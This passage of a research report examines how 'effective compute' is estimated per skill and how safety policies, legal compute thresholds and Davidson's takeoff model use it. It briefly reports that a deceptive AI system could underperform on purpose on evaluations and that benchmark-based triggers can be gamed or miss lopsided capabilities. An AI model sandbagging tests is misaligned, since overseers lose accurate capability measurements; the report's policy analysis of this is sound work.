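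The fitting procedure also allows negative weights. Effective compute is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest skill equivalents only if the combined score rises with each skill, so a negative weight can put it outside that range. Suppose the weight on recall in the same example is minus a tenth of the weight on reasoning. The new system's combined score is 50 − 3 = 47, and the reference's score rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If the reference curves continued far enough, the system's poor recall would raise its effective compute to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its reasoning equivalent of 10²⁶.

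The method has passed some demanding tests on conventional language models. In most experiments, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. In May 2024 they published predictions for future models, which held up well when they later checked them against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on the two agent tests from the results of weaker models.

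The conversion to FLOP is less reliable than these predictions. The Llama 2 models in the analysis have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained them all on the same number of tokens, so their compute covers only a tenfold range. An effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP would be more than ten times the compute of the largest model.

### A separate efficiency for each skill

Another way to handle differences between families is to estimate how efficiently each one turns compute into each skill. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, borrowed a formula that economists use to describe how firms turn inputs such as labour into output. Two firms with the same inputs may produce different amounts because one is more efficient. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the level of a skill is:

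θ = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃(log N)(log D)

The efficiency term α is different for each family and each skill. It accounts for family differences that the formula leaves out, such as the quality of data and post-training. The slopes β₁, β₂ and β₃ differ between skills but are the same for all families. The score on each benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the skills, with an allowance for guessing.

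Sharing the slopes makes the calculation feasible because most families contain only a few models. With 30 families, 12 benchmarks and three skills, the formula has 159 adjustable numbers. A simpler method that gives each family a separate starting point on every benchmark has 396. When Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the scores of larger models from the smallest model in the same family, their errors were often smaller than those of the simpler methods.

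A multiplier for each skill follows from the formula if parameters and tokens matter equally and the last term is zero. The skill then depends only on training compute, C:

θ = α + β log C

Let α₁ be the new family's efficiency and α₀ the reference family's. To match the new family's skill at compute C, the reference family needs G times as much compute, where:

G = exp((α₁ − α₀)/β)

G is the compute-equivalent gain for that skill. If the new family's reasoning efficiency is 0.6 higher than the reference family's and the slope for reasoning is 0.2, its reasoning gain is exp(0.6/0.2) = exp(3), or about 20. If its recall efficiency is 0.3 lower and the slope for recall is 0.3, its recall gain is exp(−0.3/0.3) = exp(−1), or about 0.37. The new family's reasoning-equivalent compute is then about 55 times its knowledge-equivalent compute.

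Maia Polo and colleagues find that instruction tuning changes a model's ability to follow instructions much more than extra parameters or tokens do. Converting that change into effective compute would mean dividing it by the small slope of ability against compute, which would give a very large and not very informative multiplier, like InstructGPT's 3,900-fold gain on human preferences.

### What a difference in efficiency is worth

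A later method by some of the same researchers makes it possible to do this calculation with real numbers. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed 285 models from 170 families on the same 12 benchmarks, counting a fine-tuned model as belonging to a different family from its base model. They set the number of skills at four, using a standard statistical criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra complexity.

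They tied each skill to one benchmark to make the skills easier to interpret. MATH represents mathematics, IFEval instruction following, HellaSwag common sense, and BBH logical and linguistic reasoning. They also scaled the efficiency terms to have a standard deviation of 1 across families for each skill. We can therefore ask how much more compute an average family would need to match one that is one standard deviation more efficient.

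The multiplier depends on how the average model family uses the extra compute. The table gives the multiplier for a model that starts with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, calculated from Cai and colleagues' published slopes.

| Skill | More parameters only | Both increased equally | More tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 10 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 3.3 | 5.4 | 14 |
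| Logic and language (BBH) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 190 | 16 | 22 |

When parameters and tokens are increased equally, a one-standard-deviation gain in efficiency improves the first three skills as much as using five or six times the compute would. For instruction following, the equivalent increase in compute is much larger and depends heavily on how the compute is divided between parameters and tokens, which again suggests that compute is a poor unit for that skill.

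These estimates also indicate how lopsided ordinary families are. Cai and colleagues find that families with high efficiency on BBH tend to have high efficiency on MATH and HellaSwag too, with correlations above 0.5. If the correlation were 0.5, a family's multipliers for two of these skills would typically differ by a factor of five to six, and a higher correlation would make the difference smaller. The five- to sixfold difference is close to the fivefold error estimated above for a single component, and within the 3- to 14-fold range for phi-4.

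The reference recipe has to include a rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens, usually the compute-optimal split. Without a rule, a model family with a one-standard-deviation advantage in common sense could have a gain of 3.3 or 14, depending on the split.

### Parameters or tokens for reasoning

The two methods give different results for which skills benefit from larger models and which from more training text. Maia Polo and colleagues find that reasoning depends mainly on the number of parameters and only slightly on the number of tokens. Cai and colleagues conclude that performance on knowledge questions benefits more from parameters, while reasoning may benefit more from tokens. They consider this consistent with the findings of Roberts and colleagues, who trained models specifically to compare knowledge questions with code.

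Both teams calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget for each skill. These are examples at similar budgets:

| Method and skill | Budget (FLOP) | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues, reasoning | 3.3 × 10²² | 31 | 0.18 |
| Maia Polo and colleagues, knowledge | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.37 | 15 |
| Cai and colleagues, MATH | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.18 | 15 |
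| Cai and colleagues, HellaSwag | 1.6 × 10²² | 18 | 0.15 |
| Cai and colleagues, BBH | 1.6 × 10²² | 18 | 0.15 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. The reasoning skill in Maia Polo and colleagues' work combines MATH, BBH and several other benchmarks. Cai and colleagues separate MATH from BBH and find that MATH scores depend more on tokens and BBH scores more on parameters. Since they describe BBH as a test of logical reasoning, their results don't fully support their own conclusion. The evidence on BBH is also weak, because the estimated slopes are 0.66 for parameters and 0.45 for tokens, and the difference is only about 1.1 times its standard error if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

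The way researchers define a skill can even change whether it favours parameters or tokens. Two different mixtures of Cai and colleagues' MATH and BBH skills could both reasonably be called reasoning. An equal mixture slightly favours tokens, with a slope of 0.54 for parameters and 0.61 for tokens. A mixture of 30 per cent MATH and 70 per cent BBH slightly favours parameters, with slopes of 0.59 and 0.54.

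Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their data can determine the skills only up to a transformation that mixes them together, so many sets of skills predict exactly the same scores. They choose the set that is easiest to interpret and then name the skills in it. Cai and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by tying each skill to a benchmark, but their result then depends on which benchmarks they pick.

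Maia Polo and colleagues find that their knowledge skill, which comes mainly from ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, depends more on training tokens than on parameters. Cai and colleagues associate the same three benchmarks with their common-sense skill, but find that it depends more on parameters. These findings contradict each other even though the two papers share some methods, authors and data, and different definitions don't fully explain why. Both analyses rely on models that companies happened to release, so the effects of model size and amount of text are hard to separate from other differences between model families.

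The allocations in the table are also more extreme than the evidence justifies. Without the last term in the skill formula, each skill is linear in the logarithms of N and D. The calculation then puts as much of the budget as possible into whichever has the larger slope, however small the difference. Most of the token counts in the table are the limits the researchers set to stay within their data. Few developers would train a model with 0.37 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 40,000 tokens per parameter.

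Such a model would be particularly bad at factual recall, because at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could store only about 90 megabytes of facts, however much text it was trained on. ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande test grade-school science and common sense, and a model may need much less storage for those than for the dates and names in SimpleQA. Neither method includes a closed-book factual quiz, so neither directly estimates knowledge-equivalent compute as this report defines it. On whether adding parameters especially helps recall, I would rely on the controlled experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Roberts and colleagues.

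### Which systems each method can rate

Once the reference curve and task weights are set, Ruan's conversion needs only the new system's benchmark scores, so it can rate models such as GPT-4, whose developers don't disclose their size or training compute. The system could have any architecture as long as it can be run on the benchmarks.

The fitted weights may still not hold for a system with an unusual balance of skills. They come from data on models in which reasoning and knowledge mostly rise together, with few examples of strong reasoning and very weak recall. The formula also adds the skills up, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. In some tasks, such as medical diagnosis, it can't, so the formula could predict too high a score for a system that reasons well but knows little.

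Sloth has the same additive structure but needs more information. The developer must disclose the number of parameters and training tokens, and in most cases researchers also need scores from at least one model in the same family to estimate its efficiency. Maia Polo and colleagues also offer a version that predicts some benchmarks well, but because it assumes every family has the same efficiency, it would not be useful for measuring how an unusual design differs from the rest.

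Parameter and token counts are ambiguous for some designs. A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an active number of parameters, and a looped model reuses its parameters. The formula takes only one parameter count, so the efficiency term has to account for the difference. A fixed term can do this at one model size, but not across sizes if the design's advantage grows or shrinks with size.

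The assumption of shared slopes is the most serious limitation for new designs. It makes a skill's compute-equivalent gain the same at every scale, but slopes differ between LSTMs and Transformers, and even between successive generations of Llama in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Suppose researchers measure a small model from a new family and use the average slope of 0.168 to predict the effective compute of a model from the same family trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Their prediction will be about seven times too high if the true slope is 0.12, as for Llama 3.1, and nearly four times too low if it is 0.20.

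Cai and colleagues suggest that future work could use different slopes for different model families. Their method provides prediction intervals, which contained nearly all the observed scores for the larger models they held back. But each of those models had smaller models from the same family in the data, so the test doesn't show whether the intervals would be wide enough for a system unlike any in the data.

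For a single unusual system, measuring each skill directly against a reference family is safer than using Ruan's fitted weights or Sloth. Researchers need the fitted weights only to predict results on a task they can't run, and Sloth only to predict the performance of models that nobody has trained yet.

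## What safety policies and forecasts need from the measure

Under a safety policy, a company uses effective compute to judge whether its newest model has improved enough to need another round of safety tests, while a forecaster uses it to estimate how fast AI systems in general are improving. A fivefold error could lead the company to skip tests it should have run. In a forecast that spans several factors of ten, the same error shifts the predicted date by a year or two.

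### When to test a model again

Thorough safety tests take a lot of staff time, so companies want a simple rule for deciding when a model has changed enough to need them. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to run the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's early policy called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler cite both policies and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework when they describe how companies can use effective compute to choose when to test.

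Larsen points out that OpenAI's policy didn't define effective compute. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning, and gave loss on a test set as one way to track it. Larsen objects that this definition doesn't settle which techniques belong to the baseline or at what scale to compare models. It also leaves open how to treat enhancements that improve task performance without improving loss.

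That last omission could have hidden a large change. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o, and writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss on ordinary text. A model like o1 would probably not have set off a fourfold trigger based on loss, but it would have set off one based on GPQA Diamond, since Ho and Berg put the gain on that test at about ninefold.

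Later versions based the rule on more relevant tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model was "notably more capable" if automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered a new assessment. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise measure of their effect. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer ordered an assessment.

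The first policy had also called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model still needed a sixfold scale-up to reach a dangerous ability. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict a buffer. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure. A single gain like o1's would have used up a buffer of that size.

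### A strong reasoner that stays below the trigger

Suppose the last model a company tested thoroughly was an ordinary one, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using the invented reference recipe from earlier. It scores 30 on reasoning and 60 on recall. The company then builds the lopsided system from the same example, which scores 50 on reasoning and 30 on recall. Suppose also that the ability of concern, such as working out why a dangerous laboratory procedure keeps failing, depends on reasoning, and that the system can look up the facts it needs.

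If recall makes up 80 per cent of the company's automated test, the new system's effective compute is about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the last model's. A trigger set at a fourfold increase therefore doesn't fire, although the system's reasoning-equivalent compute has risen 100-fold. It also doesn't fire if the test is split equally between reasoning and recall. The trigger fires only if reasoning makes up at least three-quarters of the test.

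The search tool's effect on the result depends on which models can use it. In the table, recall still makes up 80 per cent of the test, and any model with search is assumed to score 80 on recall.

| Who can search during the test | New system's combined score | Last model's combined score | Effective compute (last model without search = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 34 | 54 | 0.08 |
| Only the new system | 74 | 54 | 13 |
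| Every model, including the reference models | 74 | 70 | 100 |

In the second row the trigger fires, but it would also fire if the company gave the search tool to the old model, because that would raise the old model's effective compute nearly eightfold. In the third row, every model gets the same recall score, so they differ only in reasoning, and the calculation gives the full 100-fold rise. But that rise is calculated from a score difference of only 4 points. A fourfold rise would change the score by only 1.2 points, which measurement error could easily hide.

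Real models can be lopsided enough for this to matter. If Qwen 2.5 14B had been the last model tested, phi-4 would have crossed a fourfold trigger on MATH, where its multiple was 6.0, but not on SimpleQA, where its multiple was 0.44 as reported or 2.1 with phi-3's score. Anthropic's 2025 rule, which referred to risk-relevant domains and not to general knowledge, might have handled such a model well. The six-month limit would also have forced a new assessment, but the company could have used the model for months before then.

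A company can avoid the problem by giving each skill its own trigger and running the full tests when any of them fires. This produces more false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a fourfold rise, and the errors are independent, at least one will do so 40 per cent of the time. A company should accept a fair number of false alarms, because each wastes some staff time, whereas a missed rise could leave a dangerous ability unexamined.

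### What replaced the fourfold rule

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the version that took effect on 8 July has no effective-compute trigger. Under the policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

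Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis between reports for some models. One rule covers the release of a model that Anthropic judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy doesn't define this phrase numerically. If a model were better at reasoning but worse at recall, Anthropic would have to decide which skills matter, and the policy doesn't specify how.

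Another rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This rule suits lopsided systems better because it refers to particular dangers, but it still depends on Anthropic noticing the danger, which requires some testing.

The frameworks of all three companies now centre on capability thresholds, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as triggering stronger security and deployment controls. A company must still decide when to check whether a model has reached a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on this, and gave one company 0 per cent for evaluation frequency because its framework specified neither a change in effective compute nor a fixed period that would prompt an evaluation.

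### Legal thresholds in raw compute

Laws have mostly used raw training compute. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order that is no longer in force required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler favour raw compute as a first filter because a developer usually knows the figure before training starts and outsiders can verify it. Regulators can then apply more expensive capability tests to the few models above the threshold.

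Heim and Koessler call effective compute a highly promising metric but advise against using it in regulation for now. Developers can calculate it only after training, and regulators would need access to company secrets to check it. It also tracks risk only as well as the test used to measure it. If that test is loss, effective compute is about as good a guide to risk as raw compute, but it looks like a better one. They suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks might eventually make effective compute something like GDP per capita for AI, but someone would have to decide how to weight the benchmarks.

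Those weights could determine whether phi-4 crosses a legal threshold. Its effective compute is about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on MATH, 5 × 10²⁵ on GPQA and at most 3 × 10²⁴ on SimpleQA, so it would exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on GPQA but not on the other two tests. The GPQA figure is too unreliable to settle a legal dispute, but even with better data the regulator would have to choose how to weight the tests.

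Raw compute avoids that ambiguity, but a threshold based on it can miss the system. The lopsided system in the example took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold, so a regulator who used compute as the only filter would never test it. By the rough estimate earlier, gpt-oss-120b took 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the threshold, yet it scored 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o.

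In 2024 Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could account for improvements in post-training by adding a safety buffer of about tenfold. They thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Ho and Berg's ninefold estimate for o1 would use up almost all of this buffer, and the 260-fold figure from Epoch AI's slope for GPQA would far exceed it.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that nobody has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other figure, and that the rules don't specify how to count FLOPs precisely enough to prevent evasion. Better data and more computation when answering also let smaller models do more. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 per cent as many parameters.

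Such comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they appear, because they use parameter counts instead of training compute. The o1 example supports Hooker's argument more directly, since o1's training compute hardly changed.

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind give a similar example. DeepSeek R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model. The compute count used in law would therefore rise by only about 20 per cent. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, so adding all training compute together caused little distortion.

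They still see a use for compute thresholds, because they expect the most capable models to keep coming from the largest training budgets and think a threshold only needs to identify models that deserve a closer look. But they recommend combining thresholds with benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating particular applications or whole companies.

The EU AI Act already lets regulators use both compute and benchmarks to classify models. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a developer could use distillation to keep a capable model below 10²⁵ FLOP. Fenwick notes that this may not get around the rules, because regulators can also classify a model using "indicators and benchmarks". They could use the same provision to cover a model that reasons well but recalls few facts, if they choose benchmarks that reveal its reasoning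 ability.

Specialised systems fit a common compute threshold even less well. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools built for biology generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Researchers also know less about how these tools' abilities grow with compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names the large differences in compute between models for text, images and other kinds of data as a known weakness of these thresholds.

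### Thresholds that move

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as companies build larger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Regulators could instead set the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run so far. The median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

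A threshold that rises with the largest training runs keeps the workload manageable but makes the problem with small reasoning models worse. The threshold rises while better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a company could train a model as capable as last year's largest one and stay further below the threshold than it would have a year earlier.

Hooker also recommends a moving threshold, set at a percentile of the models released each year, but she would base it on an index of several measures rather than on compute alone. A model that reasons well could then exceed the threshold even if it used little compute. However, if the index averaged the measures, weak recall could still offset strong reasoning.

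*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as the main trigger for a pause in AI development. It argues that tests can miss risks nobody has thought of, so regulators should use test results to adjust the compute threshold over time. This works if models with the same compute have similar abilities, but no single adjustment is right for systems with very different designs. A threshold low enough to catch the small reasoner in the example would also cover many ordinary models with a tenth as much compute as those the EU now targets.

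### Triggers based on benchmark scores

Larsen proposes that company rules require the full safety tests after every 5 per cent improvement on a simple benchmark such as MMLU, GPQA or GAIA, instead of after every twofold rise in effective compute. The benchmark costs little to run, and the rule works for a new design without anyone having to decide how much compute an older one would have needed to match it.

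With one benchmark and a fixed reference curve, a trigger stated in benchmark points can be converted into one stated in effective compute. Epoch AI's slope for GPQA Diamond is 12 points for each tenfold rise in compute, so a 5-point gain corresponds to a 2.6-fold rise in effective compute, which lies between OpenAI's old trigger and Anthropic's. Anthropic's fourfold rise corresponds to 7.2 points. A trigger stated in points gives the same information without the uncertainty of the curve.

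If a trigger is stated in points, the company must keep replacing its benchmarks, because a model that already scores 90 per cent can improve by 5 points only twice. Small tests are also noisy. If two equally capable models score around 50 per cent on GPQA Diamond and their errors are independent, the second would score at least 5 points above the first about one time in six. Repeated runs or a larger set of questions would reduce the noise.

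Larsen's proposal also doesn't solve the problem of lopsided systems unless the company tracks several benchmarks separately. A trigger based on a mixed test such as MMLU, whether stated in points or in FLOP, could miss a gain in reasoning that comes with a loss of recall.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses benchmarks to decide which companies should have their systems audited. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of capability tests. This definition doesn't mention compute, and its threshold rises as the best systems improve. However, a system with an unusual balance of skills could be more than a year behind on average while leading on one dangerous skill. The paper acknowledges that thresholds may also need to cover particularly dangerous narrow systems.

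One objection to Larsen's proposal is that developers can manipulate a benchmark score more easily than a count of FLOPs. Larsen calls this a real concern but replies that effective compute has the same weakness, because it is calculated from a benchmark. A company could make its model do badly on that benchmark and then claim that effective compute hadn't risen, even if the model was clearly more capable overall.

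Heim and Koessler agree that both are open to this. They add that a company could choose which tests to run, and that a deceptive AI system could underperform on purpose. They consider loss harder to manipulate, but a measure based on loss may not reflect improvements like o1's. Larsen's reply therefore holds against effective compute calculated from benchmarks, but not against raw compute, which stays the same however badly a model performs on a test.

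A score can also fall without any attempt to deceive. Phi-4's SimpleQA score fell when the model was trained to decline questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. A company that tracked only that score might have mistaken the gain in reliability for a loss of capability.

### Measuring the rate of progress

Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses the idea of effective compute in one place. Its threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, if automation is a plausible cause. According to a footnote, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling that rate would give about an 81-fold scaleup in one year, equal to two years of normal progress.

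If a company overstates every model's effective compute by a factor of five, the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same. But a shift in the balance of skills does affect the ratio. Suppose effective compute had been rising ninefold a year, and then reasoning-equivalent compute rises 81-fold in a year while knowledge-equivalent compute still rises ninefold. Averaging the logarithms gives a 27-fold rise, so on a log scale the rate of progress has doubled in reasoning but not overall. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a change in the mix of skills would make it harder still.

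### Davidson's model of AI takeoff

Forecasters use effective compute to describe growth over much longer periods. Tom Davidson built one of the best-known models of this kind in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). It estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

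The model treats this as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the "effective FLOP gap", the factor by which effective compute must grow between the two levels. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible. Three quantities multiply together to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

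Their growth rates therefore add. In a simple version of the model without help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap of 4 orders of magnitude takes 4/0.5 = 8 years.

Davidson then models human investment in more detail, which lengthens his best-guess case to about 12 years because it includes further bottlenecks. Letting AI automate part of the work on software, chips and the wider economy shortens it to about 5 years, since each advance speeds up the next. Finally, he runs the model many times with different assumptions and gets a median of about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

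The framework assumes that developers reach human-level AI by improving and scaling up current approaches. It also assumes that better software only reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability, and that enough compute would have been sufficient even with the ideas of 2020. These assumptions allow a single number to represent all progress. Davidson also lists as a limitation that the model leaves out training data and practice environments.

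### How much error a forecast can tolerate

A rough number is good enough for this kind of forecast as long as the balance of skills doesn't change much. The earlier calculation from Ruan and colleagues' results suggested that one number typically misstates an individual skill by a factor of five, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, that error amounts to about 1.4 years, which is small next to Davidson's own uncertainty about the gap, from one to eight orders of magnitude, or 2 to 16 years. But for a company that tests its models after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a fivefold error is larger than the interval between tests.

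Davidson's forecast also weights tasks by their economic value, which is a better source of weights than most benchmark averages have. His milestones allow many narrow systems to share the work, so a reasoner with weak recall can contribute by automating the tasks it does well while other systems, or the same system with a search tool, handle the rest.

Differences between skills matter more as AI gets close to automating every task, because full automation requires even the slowest skill to reach the necessary level. Suppose reasoning-equivalent compute grows tenfold a year and knowledge-equivalent compute threefold. Closing a gap of four orders of magnitude then takes 4 years in reasoning and 8.4 years in recall. A forecaster who relied on reasoning benchmarks would predict automation 4.4 years too early for any task that needed the extra recall, unless search tools supplied it.

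Davidson warns that the framework can't directly predict when AI will reach some milestones that matter for safety, such as becoming superhuman at persuasion or aware of its own situation. Those abilities may rise with effective compute, but a company has to test a particular model to know whether it has them. Safety policies therefore need a skill profile, even where a single number is enough for forecasts.

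### New paradigms and gains that don't last

Davidson's assumption about current approaches could fail if someone discovers a much better way of building AI. The definition of effective compute would still apply, but the old approach might need an enormous or even infinite amount of compute to match the new one.

In a later discussion, Davidson describes a hypothetical new paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A tenfold increase in compute under the new paradigm would then match about ten orders of magnitude under the old one. This improvement would be modest in the new units, but in the old units it would equal more than a decade of progress at the 2020 to 2025 rate. Davidson has also measured progress in years at that rate, which avoids huge numbers of FLOP but still requires some way to compare the new systems with the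 old.

A forecaster has to measure the gap in effective compute and the rate of growth in the same units. In Davidson's example, a gap of four orders of magnitude under the old paradigm would take only 2.5 times as much compute to cross under the new one. Someone who measured the gap in the old units and growth in the new ones would expect takeoff to last years when it might take months.

Other critics think forecasts credit software with too much progress. They argue that many apparent efficiency gains disappear at larger scales, because a technique helps with only a few abilities or relies on special data that runs out. Some gains in published training curves may also disappear once both models being compared finish training. They think only improvements of perhaps 1.5-fold a year persist over many orders of magnitude of scale, including those from mixture-of-experts designs.

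A gain in one skill may also come with a loss in another, as in the phi-4 team's experiments with synthetic text. A forecaster who calculated software progress from MATH alone would count the gain but miss the loss, and would project the gain forward to every kind of task.

The size of the correction depends on how much of the forecast growth comes from software. Davidson wrote in 2023 that software efficiency was doubling roughly once a year. If his simple model uses that rate but efficiency actually grows 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows by 0.375 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, and crossing the gap takes almost 11 years instead of 8.
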